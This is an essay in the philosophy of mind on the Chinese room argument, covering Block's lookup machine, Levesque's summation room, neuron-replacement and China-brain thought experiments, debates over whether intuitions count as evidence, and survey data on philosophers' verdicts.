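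In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that does work like this. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour. Suppose programmers have listed all those in which the machine's side makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person responds, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

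Block's machine would pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up its replies in a list. He concluded that it would have no intelligence, and that how a system produces its answers matters as well as how good they are. Functionalists can agree, since nothing in the machine plays the causal role of a belief or a memory. So the example counts against the Turing test but not against strong AI. Defenders of strong AI say that the *right* program is enough for understanding, but they don't say that every program with the right answers is. Readers who picture Searle's rule book as Block's list may be right that it contains no understanding, but they are judging a different program from the kind strong AI's defenders have in mind.

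### The summation room

Nobody could ever build Block's machine either, except for very short conversations. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque used this fact against Searle. Searle had answered the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the rule book and still understands no Chinese. Levesque replied that it depends on the book. A thorough manual of Chinese for English speakers would also enable the man to answer the questions, he said, and the man would learn Chinese by memorising it. Levesque wanted to show that every book good enough for the job would have this effect. But he admitted that nobody knew what a rule book for Chinese would look like, so he considered a simpler task.

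In Levesque's summation room, a man who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to hand back their sums. His first rule book, Book A, contains all the answers. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on to a depth of twenty. The man finds the entry for his list and copies out the sum. He gives the right answer every time, but Levesque agrees that he isn't adding.

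But Book A can't exist. Each of the twenty numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values, so the book needs

(10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries.

Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ of the answers in Book A. The usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰ atoms, which would raise that to about 10¹²⁰ answers per atom. Yet the list of numbers the man receives would fit easily on one page.

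Book B is a pamphlet with a table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque says that a man who memorises it has learned to add. He may not know that he has, because the book needn't mention numbers and could use unfamiliar signs instead of our digits.

One possible book between these two uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10²⁰ entries. Levesque thought this was about the limit of what people could build. The man uses the device to work through his list, one number at a time. Levesque argues that this is still adding, with blocks of ten digits in place of single digits. He concludes that a man following any book that could exist has to take the numbers apart and put the results together step by step, and that doing this is adding.

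His arithmetic proves only that no book can list all the answers. He then relies on a reasonable judgement about what counts as adding, though he allows that we are "extending a courtesy" to the man with Book B, who strictly speaking has learned to add only lists of this size. We say the man can add because we see how easily his method extends to longer lists.

### From sums to Chinese

Levesque argues that if nobody can fake something as simple as a twelve-digit answer to a list of numbers, nobody can fake an unrestricted conversation in Chinese. He is surely right that no one could hold such a conversation by looking up complete replies. But Searle meant his argument to cover any program, including programs that compute their answers, so he can give the operator the Chinese equivalent of Book B.

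Levesque would say that the operator then learns Chinese, as the man with Book B learns to add. But suppose the man has learned Book B in unfamiliar signs. If we show him a bowl of apples and ask which sign goes with it, he can't tell us, and he doesn't know that the signs have anything to do with quantities. He can add without understanding what his sums are about. Similarly, the operator Searle describes can produce the right Chinese replies without knowing what they mean. The comparison supports Levesque only if understanding Chinese, like adding, consists in carrying out the right steps, and Searle denies this.

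The summation room does correct the picture of the rule book as a list of answers, though. A program that can discuss anything must have some compact way of keeping track of who ordered what, what people want and why a remark is funny. Dennett later complained that Searle doesn't deny that a program can have all this structure, but discourages readers from thinking about it. Once we do think about it, we can no longer dismiss the program as merely looking up answers, but we still have to decide whether its structure amounts to understanding.

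### Replacing a brain cell by cell

In these versions, we start with a man and some paper and ask whether there is a mind there. In his 1980 commentary, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn started instead with someone who certainly has a mind and changed what that person is made of. He imagined a surgeon replacing your brain cells, a few at a time, with computer chips that respond to every input exactly as the cells did. On Searle's view, as Pylyshyn understood it, you would go on talking just as you do now, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". He expected readers to find this hard to believe.

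The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with the Chinese room. A disease destroys a patient's neurons one after another, and surgeons replace them with artificial ones controlled remotely from the Chinese room. Whenever an artificial neuron receives a signal, a light goes on in the room, and Searle works valves and switches as his program directs, so that the neuron releases its chemicals just when the original would have. He doesn't know what the controls are for. The rest of the patient's brain receives its usual signals, so she behaves as she always did. The encyclopedia asks whether she will notice anything as the disease spreads and, if so, when and why.

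If she stops understanding English when Searle takes over one particular neuron, it is hard to see what was special about that neuron. If her understanding fades gradually, she never complains of it, because she says what she would have said anyway. Many people would rather conclude that she understands English throughout.

But at the end of the process, a man is working valves by following a program he doesn't understand, in a system that copies the activity of a human brain. This is very nearly Searle's own case of the water pipes, which he thought obviously understood nothing. Apart from the patient's body, the main difference is the order in which we hear the story. We are inclined to say that the system understands if we hear about the patient first, and that it doesn't if we hear about the plumbing first, so at least one of these intuitions must be wrong.

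This doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Small changes can add up to a large one. A man can go bald even though no single hair makes the difference, and a defender of Searle can say that understanding disappears in the same way. But unlike baldness, this loss would be invisible to everyone, apparently including the patient.

Searle also has an answer to the version with chips. According to Dennett, Searle regarded it as an empirical question whether silicon chips can produce real understanding. If they can, he would say that the patient with chips in her head understands English because of what the chips can do physically, not because of their program. Searle can't give this answer when a man with valves does the work of every cell, because nobody thinks that valves have the special powers of a brain. But the man would have to do the work of billions of neurons in real time. No person could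 work that fast, and Searle's own story has a similar problem because its operator must be impossibly patient.

### Neurons that doubt, and meat that thinks

In one of the stories that Searle's critics tell, we already know that the person understands English. David Cole, in *Thought and thought experiments* (1984), imagined that each of his own neurons is conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each one is fully aware of its neighbours dousing it with chemicals and of squirting chemicals at them in turn. If told that together they produced a person who understands English, the neurons would find this very implausible, because none of them understands English and all they ever do is squirt chemicals.

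Cole's neurons would be wrong, since Cole does understand English. Like them, the operator knows what he does himself and finds it incredible that this could add up to understanding Chinese. Copeland invented his cleaner to show that what is true of a part need not be true of the whole. Cole's neurons also help explain why the inference from part to whole is so tempting. Searle tells his story from the point of view of a part, and from there it seems unbelievable that the whole could understand Chinese.

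Searle could agree that the neurons are wrong and still say that the operator is right, because he thinks brains have the physical powers needed for understanding and rooms don't. Cole's story gives him no reason to change his mind about that. But it means he can't support his view of the room by pointing out how things seem to the man inside.

Pinker ends his discussion of Searle with a science fiction story by the American writer Terry Bisson (1991), in which an alien doubts that a brain made of meat can think. Two aliens are discussing the creatures who have been sending radio messages from a distant planet. One has taken some of them aboard a ship, probed them and found that they are made entirely of meat. The other suggests that they might have a brain of electron plasma inside their heads, but the first replies that the meat does the thinking. "You're asking me to believe in thinking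 meat!" the doubter protests. He eventually gives way, and the two agree to erase the records and pretend that the planet is empty.

The doubter in Bisson's story objects to meat only because it is meat. Searle is more careful and doesn't rule out any particular material. The story is therefore a better answer to people who laugh at a mind made of water pipes, or of toilet paper and stones, than to Searle's narrow argument.

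But an alien could also give a reason like Searle's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested in 2002 that one could turn the Chinese room argument against human brains, since they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. An alien who reasoned like this would conclude that people don't understand anything. Searle would answer that brains do understand, as each of us knows from our own case. The alien would lack this evidence about us, as we lack it about the room.

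### Do opposed intuitions cancel out?

With so many stories on each side, one might ignore them all. The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed in 2013 that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers intuitions unreliable and gives the Chinese room as an example.

The "opposite" half of this is plausible, because an inventive critic can usually write a story that prompts the opposite verdict. But the two stories may not be equally good. It is hard, for instance, to think of one that would persuade people that Block's machine understands what it prints. And when two witnesses contradict each other, we ask which one was in a position to know rather than ignoring both.

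The judgement that the operator himself doesn't understand Chinese holds up well. It makes no difference whether he is fast or slow, or whether he has a list of answers or 28,000 volumes of parameters. Even if he controls a patient's neurons and she speaks perfect Chinese, the words mean nothing to him. Hauser and Levesque have argued for doubting this judgement, but no retelling of the story makes it natural to say that the operator follows the conversation.

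The judgement that the whole system understands nothing is not stable across versions of the thought experiment. Most of us are confident of it when we imagine a book of answers, less so when we imagine a program that reasons about the story, and many of us reverse it when the system started out as a living patient. Searle needs this judgement to infer from the operator's lack of understanding that the system doesn't understand either. Strong AI's defenders have an explanation for the variation, since they think the program's organisation matters and some versions draw more attention to it than others.

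Cole's and Bisson's stories have an advantage over Searle's because we know that the doubters in them are mistaken. A brain can produce understanding that none of its cells has, and meat can think. Nobody knows independently whether a room with the right program understands Chinese. But the doubters' mistake shows only that such a system can seem incapable of understanding and still understand. The story about the patient comes closest to supporting strong AI, but its verdict that she goes on understanding is as untested as Searle's verdict on the pipes.

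## When does an intuition about a strange system count against a theory of mind?

Gottfried Leibniz reached a verdict like Searle's on the water pipes long before there were computers. In section 17 of the *Monadology*, he imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until we could walk into it as we walk into a mill. Inside, we would find only parts pushing one another, and "never anything by which to explain a perception" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

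Leibniz thought that a visitor could see everything the mill does and still find nothing that explains perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would find no explanation either, since they would see little more than chemicals squirting between cells. Leibniz could accept this because he didn't think that any material thing perceives, but Searle can't, because he thinks that brains produce understanding. Anyone who agrees with Searle about brains needs a reason to trust the intuition about the mill but not the same intuition about the brain.

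### The nation of China

Twentieth-century versions of the mill thought experiment used people instead of wheels. In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich published a story in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Davis described a giant robot whose pain, if functionalism is true, would consist of office staff making telephone calls.

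The best-known case comes from Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), which first targets a simple version of functionalism based on machine tables. A machine table lists, for each combination of state and input, the output and the next state. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for a dime. In its first state, it gives a Coke for a dime and stays in that state, but gives nothing for a nickel and moves to its second state. In the second state, it gives a Coke for another nickel and returns to the first. Nobody thinks that the machine wants the second nickel, but according to this version of functionalism, every mental state is a state in some such table, though a vastly larger one.

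Block imagined a body like yours with a hollow head full of little men. A card on the wall shows the current state, and lights show the input from the senses. Each man is responsible for one line of your machine table. For example, when the card reads "G" and light 17 goes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to "M". Together, the men make the body behave as you would.

Block then replaced the little men with the billion people of China, who run the body for an hour, using two-way radios and reading the state card from satellites. If the table is the right one, functionalism implies that this system has your mental states. But there seems to be some doubt that it has any, particularly *qualia*, the felt qualities of experiences such as pain. If the system can be in the state that functionalists identify with pain without feeling anything, then pain isn't that state.

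In most retellings of Block's thought experiment, the people of China telephone one another and each acts as a neuron. Block discussed a similar case in a note, where a billion little men each simulate one of your neurons, and wrote that intuition "seems to founder" on it. He more firmly doubted that a system has a mind when it matches a person only in its machine table. This matters for Searle because his water pipes have a connection for every synapse, which makes them more like the neuron case, about which Block was unsure.

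### How much is the doubt worth?

Block called this only a *prima facie* doubt, one that stands unless we find a reason to disregard it. He thought such appeals to intuition were notoriously fallible. Even linguists, whose data consist mainly of intuitions, reject some of them. "The horse raced past the barn fell" sounds ungrammatical, but it has the same structure as "The fish eaten in Boston stank", and linguists accept both as grammatical.

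So Block rested his case on a principle. We should not accept a doctrine that has an absurd consequence if:

- we have no independent reason to believe the consequence;
- we can't explain the absurdity away or show that it is misleading or irrelevant;
- we have no good reason to believe the doctrine in the first place.

A functionalist can therefore answer Block by showing that one of these conditions fails. Even if they all hold, the principle implies only that we should not accept the doctrine, whereas Searle set out to show that strong AI is false.

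Block also saw that the intuition might count against brains, because no physical mechanism, least of all a brain, seems a plausible seat of experience. Perhaps, then, we should doubt that creatures with brains have qualia. He answered that we know we have both brains and qualia, which gives us an overwhelming reason to ignore this doubt. We have no such reason in the case of the nation of China.

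This makes an exception for the brain but does little to support the intuition. The brain is the only mechanism for which we can check the intuition against independent knowledge, and the intuition gets it wrong. One failure doesn't prove the intuition wrong about everything else, but it should make us wary of relying on it where we can't check. Block gives a related example from biology. Before the discovery of how genes are copied, the physiologist Haldane argued that no conceivable physical mechanism could do it. Block says he was right, given the concepts of the time. Haldane's mistake was to conclude that the mechanism wasn't physical.

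Someone who doubts that a head full of little men or trained fleas could have experiences might be asked what he would say if his own head turned out to be full of them. Block thought this was a poor objection. Someone who doubts that there is a God doesn't have to give up the doubt when asked what he would say if he turned out to be God. Similarly, someone who knows that he has experiences, and doubts that a head full of fleas could have them, should also doubt that his own head is full of fleas.

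Behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. The people of China set out to imitate you, so when their artificial body screams, we can explain the scream by their plan without supposing any pain. We can likewise explain the answers from Searle's room without supposing any understanding, if its programmers wrote the rules to produce the answers a Chinese speaker would give. But that explanation removes only one reason to believe the room understands. It could still understand, because people can plan to build something with a certain property and succeed.

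Block used another story to find out what prompts the intuition. In a distant part of the universe, people smaller than our elementary particles fly tiny spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons. You settle there, eat the food and breathe the air, and after a few years your body consists mostly of these ships. Block thought you would still think and feel pain. So the presence of minds among its parts can't be what makes the nation of China seem mindless. He suggested that we are guided by the reasonable view that our mental states depend on our psychology, our neurophysiology, or both. Being made of spaceships changes neither, but the nation of China may lack both.

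This gives the intuition a rational basis, but it also limits what we can conclude from it. Suppose a system of little men does match human psychology, so that every true psychological theory about you is also true of it. Block agreed that this is an independent reason to credit the system with whatever mental states psychology deals with. For example, if psychologists find that remembering consists in storing a sentence-like object, and one of the little men has stored the right object, we may have reason to say that the system remembers. He still doubted that the system would have qualia, which he thought might not be a matter for psychology at all. Beliefs seemed to him to depend on functional organisation in a way that qualia don't.

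Understanding a story about a hamburger seems more like remembering or believing than like feeling a pain. If it is, Block's conditions help Searle less than one might expect, because they count against a program that merely produces the right answers but not in the same way against one that works as a Chinese speaker's mind does. Searle could reply that nothing really remembers or believes unless it is conscious or could become so, but that claim comes from his own theory of the mind, not from Block's conditions.

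### A word, a necessity or a discovery

Strong AI holds that running the right program is enough for understanding. This might be:

- a claim about meaning, that anyone who grasps the word "understand" can work out that it applies to whatever runs the program;
- a claim about necessity, that nothing could possibly run the program without understanding;
- an empirical identity, that understanding turns out to be the running of a certain kind of program, as water turned out to be H₂O.

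Intuition can count most strongly against the claim about what mental terms mean. Some functionalists, including the philosophers David Lewis and David Armstrong, hoped to define mental states using platitudes that everybody knows, such as that injuries cause pain. If competent speakers who know how the room works still refuse to say that it understands Chinese, a definition of understanding that implies it does is probably wrong.

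According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that Searle was "merely exploring facts about the English word *understand*", which people are reluctant to use except in stereotypical conditions, and that nothing of scientific importance depended on this. But if strong AI is a claim about the word, we need those facts to assess it. Pinker's point about stereotypes is stronger. People hesitate to call a tomato a fruit, although it is one, because it isn't a typical example. The Chinese room is very far from a typical case of understanding, so our reluctance to say that it understands may come from its strangeness rather than from what the word means.

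If strong AI is a claim about necessity, one possible exception refutes it, even if that exception never exists. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt (2002) distinguished "logical strong AI", on which passing the Turing test guarantees understanding, from "empirical strong AI", on which someone could write a program that meets our ordinary standards for understanding. They thought Searle had refuted the logical thesis, which is a claim about necessity, but had left the empirical one untouched. They examined three existing programs and found the evidence for the empirical thesis overwhelming. They even thought it easier to establish understanding in a machine than in a person, because we can see exactly how the machine works.

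This distinction is useful, but neither thesis is quite the one Searle attacked. Logical strong AI says that *any* program that passes the test understands. Block's machine that looks up every reply in a list already refutes that, and functionalists readily give it up. Empirical strong AI says only that some programmed computer could understand, not that its program would be enough by itself. Simon and Eisenstadt's programs learned what words apply to with the help of sensory input, which a sealed computer running the same program wouldn't have. Searle could grant that a machine with such input understands but deny that it does so solely because of its program.

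The comparison with water and H₂O comes closer to what many defenders of strong AI have in mind. Nobody learned that water is H₂O by thinking about the word "water", and in 1700 a chemist could imagine, without apparent contradiction, that it contained no hydrogen. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that water without hydrogen is nevertheless impossible. Since water is H₂O, a liquid without hydrogen could at most look and taste like water. If understanding is running a certain program, an imagined room that runs it without understanding may be impossible in the same way. A defender of strong AI can also say that the room seems possible because we mistake the operator's ignorance, which is real, for the ignorance of the whole system.

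According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerome Wakefield (2003), following Block, raises "the essentialist objection" to Searle. On this view, a computational account of meaning is a scientific theory, supported by what it explains, rather than an analysis of our ordinary concepts. We should expect such theories to surprise us about unusual cases. Steam, for example, doesn't look like water, and chemists could not have found out whether it was by surveying people's opinions.

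If Wakefield is right, an intuition about the room is very weak evidence against strong AI understood as an empirical identity. But defenders of strong AI then need evidence for that identity, as chemists had for the identity of water with H2O, and Block thought that functionalists had not provided it. He suspected that functionalism had begun as a hypothesis and that people had gradually come to treat it as established fact. He rejected the argument that mental states must be functional states because psychologists will describe them by their causal relations and it is psychologists' job to find out what mental states are. The same reasoning fails in physics, he pointed out. Protons and antiprotons have matching patterns of lawlike relations, so a definition of "proton" by that pattern alone would also fit antiprotons, even though the two are different particles that annihilate each other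 when they meet. Functionalists can reply that minds are a special case, but then they need an argument specific to minds.

### Has the theory changed the subject?

A scientific theory of understanding still has to be about understanding, and one that ignores the ordinary concept may be true of something else instead. For example, SAM could meet Schank's technical sense of "understand" without understanding a story as a reader does.

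But a theory can correct the ordinary concept without changing the subject. People once counted whales as fish, and zoologists who denied this were still talking about whales and fish, because they agreed with everyone else about trout and herring. Chemists studying water likewise started with rivers and rain and asked what these had in common. If someone had said that water was a compound found only in candles, we would have concluded that he meant something else by the word.

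A theory of understanding has to fit most of the clear cases. A fluent reader of Chinese understands the story about the hamburger, a person who has never seen a Chinese character doesn't, and a stone understands nothing. Believers in strong AI accept all of this, and most also accept that the operator in Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand the story. Searle wanted to count thermostats, adding machines and water pipes as clear cases of things that don't understand. He may be right about thermostats. But if we also count every strange system that strikes us as mindless, we rule out the theory before looking at any evidence for it.

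It is harder to say what the ordinary concept of understanding does require. Perhaps someone who understands a word must be able to use it to pick out the thing it stands for. A program in a sealed room could never do that, so a theory that credited it with full understanding might be describing something other than understanding. This objection would have more force than the bare impression that the room isn't the sort of thing that understands, because it rests on something we ordinarily demand of people. It would not apply to a robot that fetched a hamburger when asked.

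### Are intuitions evidence at all?

Philosophers disagree about whether intuitions should count as evidence for anything. George Bealer (1996), in *A Priori Knowledge and the Scope of Philosophy*, argued that they should. In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, he describes an intuition as a kind of seeming, comparable to the way things look and distinct from a belief. Two lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Similarly, it can still seem to a mathematician that there must be fewer even numbers than whole numbers, even if she knows the two can be paired one to one.

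Bealer argued that rejecting intuitions as evidence is self-defeating. Suppose someone says that only experience counts as evidence. No experience shows that this rule is correct, and to defend it she must appeal to examples where it seems to her that a person does or doesn't have good evidence. In *Debating the A Priori* (2020), written with Timothy Williamson, Paul Boghossian similarly reports that he had hoped to explain a priori knowledge without intuitions but came to think that nobody could.

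This makes it hard to dismiss the Chinese room just because it relies on intuition. But an argument that some intuitions are evidence doesn't show that every intuition is good evidence. Bealer's (1996) second argument, which bears more directly on the room, was that fully possessing a concept includes having a capacity for intuitions about how it applies. On this view, if we fully possess the concept of understanding, we have some capacity to judge correctly whether it applies to the room. Sarch (2010), in *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy*, objected that even if Bealer is right about concepts, it doesn't follow that we can answer the central questions of philosophy by reflecting on our intuitions.

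The room illustrates Sarch's point. We may have the concept of understanding and still be badly placed to apply it, because nobody can survey the billions of steps in the program. And if the concept works like that of water, possessing it fully means being ready to let investigation decide the unusual cases. Someone who sides with Bealer could answer that "understanding" isn't like "water", since we don't use it to name a stuff whose nature we have yet to discover. Searle and Wakefield disagree about almost exactly this point.

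Timothy Williamson says in *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement* (2004) that what philosophers call intuitions are just applications of our ordinary capacity for judgement, and that we call them intuitions when we have become sceptical about that capacity. Using the label then tempts us to treat our evidence as a fact about our own minds, that we are inclined to judge in a certain way, rather than a fact about the world. Williamson thinks we should resist this. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, in a passage reproduced in *Williamson on Intuitions* (2011), he writes that the mere fact that someone judges something is no reason to doubt it.

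This supports Searle's claim, in his 1980 reply to critics, that he was reporting a fact and not an inclination. But it doesn't show that every confident judgement is knowledge. One reader of the passage objected that "that's only an intuition" is a fair complaint when we have reason to think that the way a judgement was reached is unreliable. Jonathan Weinberg's *On doing better, experimental-style* makes the related point that critics who test intuitions by experiment aim to improve philosophers' methods, and that their challenge is quite unlike traditional scepticism. We can doubt our judgements about pipes and nations without doubting judgement in general.

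Williamson says that evidence in philosophy is always open to challenge, and that talk of intuition hides this. If we drop the word "intuition", Searle has to say that he *knows* the pipes don't understand Chinese. His opponents will ask how he knows, and he can't reply that it is a plain fact about himself, as he did about the operator.

Herman Cappelen goes further. According to the philosopher Ichikawa, Cappelen holds, much like Williamson and Max Deutsch, that philosophers don't use intuitions as evidence in the way critics suppose, so it doesn't matter whether intuitions are reliable. On this view, what philosophers write about their examples should contain reasons for their verdicts. Searle does give a reason for his verdict on the operator, who has no way to learn what the characters mean, but he gives no such reason for his verdict on the man together with his bits of paper.

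Searle could argue that the pipes don't understand because they lack the causal powers of a brain. But then his theory of the mind is supporting his judgement about the pipes, and he can't use the judgement to support the theory. The philosopher Avner Baz has made this complaint about Cappelen and Deutsch in general, according to Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* (2024). If an intuition is worthless without an argument behind it, and that argument is often the theory the example was meant to test, then in those cases the example can't test the theory.

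### Pointing the telescope at a tower

In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1998) compared intuitions with scientific observations. Scientists adjust their theories to fit their data, but they also throw out some data as noise, and what they can plausibly throw out depends partly on the theories they hold. Philosophers do the same with intuitions. A functionalist treats the intuition about the Chinese room as noise because her theory implies that it is wrong, while Searle treats it as an observation that refutes her theory.

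Science has a way to settle such disputes. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper response, Cummins says, was to point the telescope at something of known size, shape and distance and see what distortions it introduced. He calls this calibration, and he thinks nobody can do it for philosophical intuitions. We would need some other way of knowing the facts that the intuitions are about. Other people's intuitions won't do, because they need calibrating too, and cases on which everyone already agrees don't test anything. That leaves only a well-developed theory of the subject, but if we had one, we could use it to answer our questions without the intuitions. Cummins concludes that philosophical intuition is "epistemologically useless".

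Applied to the Chinese room, the argument would be that we can test whether our intuitions about strange systems are reliable only if we already know whether some of those systems understand. To know that, we would need a good theory of understanding. Once we had one, we could just work out what it implies about the room.

Irikefe objects that Cummins's standard is too high, since it would also rule out perception. An optician tests your eyes with a chart that she can read herself. Her own eyes were tested by another person with eyes, and eventually we reach eyesight that nobody has tested. Yet we don't conclude that eyesight is useless. Irikefe also quotes the philosopher Edouard Machery's observation that the telescope didn't meet the standard either. Galileo could check it against towers on earth but not against craters on the moon, and some of his opponents used this against him.

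A less demanding way to calibrate a method is to test it on cases where we can check its results, then carefully extend it to cases where we can't. Weinberg and his colleagues proposed this but thought that philosophers had no fruitful way of doing it yet, while Irikefe thinks they do.

Some judgements about the Chinese room meet this standard much better than others. We have a great deal of experience with people who say they can't read a language, and when we hand them a menu or a letter, they almost always turn out to be right. The operator is a person of this kind in an unusual job, so we only have to extend our ordinary judgement slightly to cover him.

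The system as a whole is more like the moon. We have learned to recognise understanding in people, and less securely in infants and animals, but never in anything made of rules, paper and a clerk. Galileo's supporters could argue that light from the moon behaves like light from a tower. We have no comparable reason to think that the signs of understanding we rely on with people work the same way for a room. Critics who feel sure that the patient still understands English after Searle takes over her neurons face the same difficulty, because we have no more experience of checking their verdict than of checking Searle's. The brain is the one mechanism for which we have been able to compare our impression with the truth, and the impression that no such thing could have a mind was mistaken.

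### Dennett and Searle in 1995

In December 1995, The New York Review of Books printed Dennett's letter about Searle's review of his book *Consciousness Explained*, together with Searle's reply. Dennett wrote that the obvious intuition about consciousness he expected to turn out false was our conviction that we know what we are talking about when we speak of "that feeling", the felt quality of a pain, as something beyond what causes the pain and what the pain makes us do.

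Dennett also said that he had postponed the big philosophical questions in his book until he had built an elaborate theory, and only then tried to show readers how they could live with its counterintuitive consequences. This is how one would argue for an empirical identity, where a good enough theory justifies overruling intuitions. He complained that Searle had no research programme, only "a set of home truths to defend".

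Searle denied that the dispute was about intuitions or even about method. He had asked his readers to pinch their left forearms. The pain they felt, he said, is part of the data that a theory of consciousness has to explain, and a theory that leaves it out "changes the subject". He agreed that intuitions are often false. Relativity refuted some of our intuitions about space and time, and neurobiology has refuted the intuition that a pain in the arm is literally located in the arm. But in those cases, how things seem can differ from how they are. Searle argued that there is no such difference for the existence of consciousness, because if it consciously seems to me that I am conscious, then I am conscious.

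That is a powerful argument about the existence of one's own pain. Dennett's theory may survive it, but he can't answer it just by pointing out that intuitions have been wrong before. The argument doesn't protect the Chinese room, however, as a remark in the same reply shows. Searle complained that Dennett had misread the room as an argument about consciousness. He said that it was about semantics, and that the man doesn't understand Chinese at all, "whether conscious or unconscious".

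If so, people can be wrong about whether they understand something. A student may think she has understood a lecture, then find that she can't do the first exercise. Someone else may be sure he has forgotten all his school French until a waiter speaks to him in Lyon and he understands. So the operator's sense that he understands nothing is good evidence, but it is less secure than a person's sense that he is in pain. We don't have even that kind of evidence about the room as a whole, because none of us has experienced being such a system.

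## Who has these intuitions, and what produces them?

Searle thought that only someone with a theory to defend could believe that the room understands Chinese. Most philosophers agree with him that it doesn't, although they may not all have interpreted the question in the same way. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, asked professional philosophers about the Chinese room in a survey in October and November 2020. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 67 per cent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", and 18 per cent "understands". The other 15 per cent gave other answers, such as that they were undecided or that the question was too unclear.

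These are percentages of 1,031 people. Another 122 skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with the issue. PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed the survey. A random sixth of them were given the Chinese room question, and the others could choose to answer it. The philosophers who got the question by chance divided in almost exactly the same way, so any tendency for volunteers to hold stronger views made little difference to the percentages.

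Specialists in the philosophy of cognitive science were much more divided. Among those who chose one of the two answers, 40 per cent said that the room understands, compared with 19 per cent of other philosophers. Perhaps the specialists know more about programs and brains, and so find Searle's story less impressive. But a student who already thinks of the mind as a kind of computer is more likely to take up cognitive science, and we can't tell from the figures whether the view or the expertise came first.

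The answers were also related to wider views about the mind. Philosophers who accepted dualism about consciousness, roughly the view that it is something over and above the physical, tended to say that the room doesn't understand. The correlation between accepting dualism and answering "understands" was −0.35, where 0 would mean no connection and −1 a perfect opposition. The connection is only moderate, but it makes the survey harder to use as evidence, because a philosopher's verdict on the room can't independently test her theory of the mind if the theory produced the verdict.

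More than half of the respondents to PhilPapers' survey worked in the United States. A later survey of 142 analytic philosophers in China took its questions from PhilPapers' main list, which didn't include the Chinese room, so we don't know how they would have judged it. The two groups differed considerably on some other thought experiments. Nearly half of the philosophers in China would enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant illusions, compared with about one in eight in PhilPapers' survey. We therefore can't assume that philosophers everywhere would judge the Chinese room as Searle does.

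### The room or the man?

PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the full wording as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" This doesn't mention the operator, the rules or the whole system. Someone who gives the systems reply could therefore choose either answer, depending on whether she took "Chinese room" to mean the man or the system. The 67 per cent may include people who agree with Searle only about the man.

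Even respondents who meant the whole room need not accept Searle's argument. The Churchlands agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese but thought the argument was no good. So we can't read the 67 per cent as the share of philosophers who think Searle refuted strong AI.

We can't read the 18 per cent as the share who believe in strong AI either. On other questions, 33 per cent accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, and 39 per cent thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, although only 3 per cent thought that the systems of 2020 were. A philosopher could accept functionalism or expect conscious AI and still deny that the room understands, for example because nothing connects its symbols to actual hamburgers.

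These answers may not be intuitions, either. Many of the philosophers had known the story for decades and had probably taught it. Some may have found Searle's verdict intuitive but decided to reject it, and the survey recorded only their final view.

### Companies and robots

Experimental philosophers use the methods of psychology to ask people who have no position to defend how cases strike them, but most of their work on minds has been about consciousness. Even that is difficult, Reuter explains in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, because "consciousness" is not an everyday word. It occurs about 21,000 times in a large collection of American English, but roughly 13,000 of those uses come from academic articles and scientific blogs. In a database of children's conversations, Reuter found a single use of "consciousness" or similar terms, by a nine-year-old reading a story in which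 a dog checks whether a sick rabbit is still conscious. The same children used "angry" 718 times. So researchers usually ask about particular states, such as pain, anger or seeing red.

A study of the Chinese room would not have this problem, because "understand" is an ordinary word. But there seems to be no well-known experiment that tells ordinary people Searle's story and asks them who or what understands Chinese. The closest evidence comes from studies of other unusual candidates for having a mind.

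In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural certain sentences about a company sounded. People found it natural to say that a company intends, wants or believes something, but strange to say that it feels joy or pain. One of the striking claims Reuter lists from this field is that we don't think entities like Microsoft feel regret. But a sentence can sound natural without being literally true. Searle had pointed out that we happily say an automatic door knows when to open. People who say that Microsoft believes something may be talking about its directors.

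In experiments published in 2010, Bryce Huebner described beings who behaved like people but had either a human or a robot body, controlled by either a brain or a computer. Participants were about as willing to attribute beliefs to the robot as to the human being, but they were less willing to say that it felt pain or happiness.

In the same year, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery compared philosophers with ordinary people. They described a simple robot that picks out a red box when told to, and asked whether it saw red. In another version, the box gives the robot an electric shock and the robot backs away, and they asked whether it felt pain. Ordinary people tended to say that the robot saw red but didn't feel pain. Philosophers tended to deny both.

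Since understanding a story seems more like believing something than like being in pain, ordinary people may be more willing than philosophers to say that the Chinese room understands. This is a guess, but a fairly cheap experiment could test it.

### The agency model

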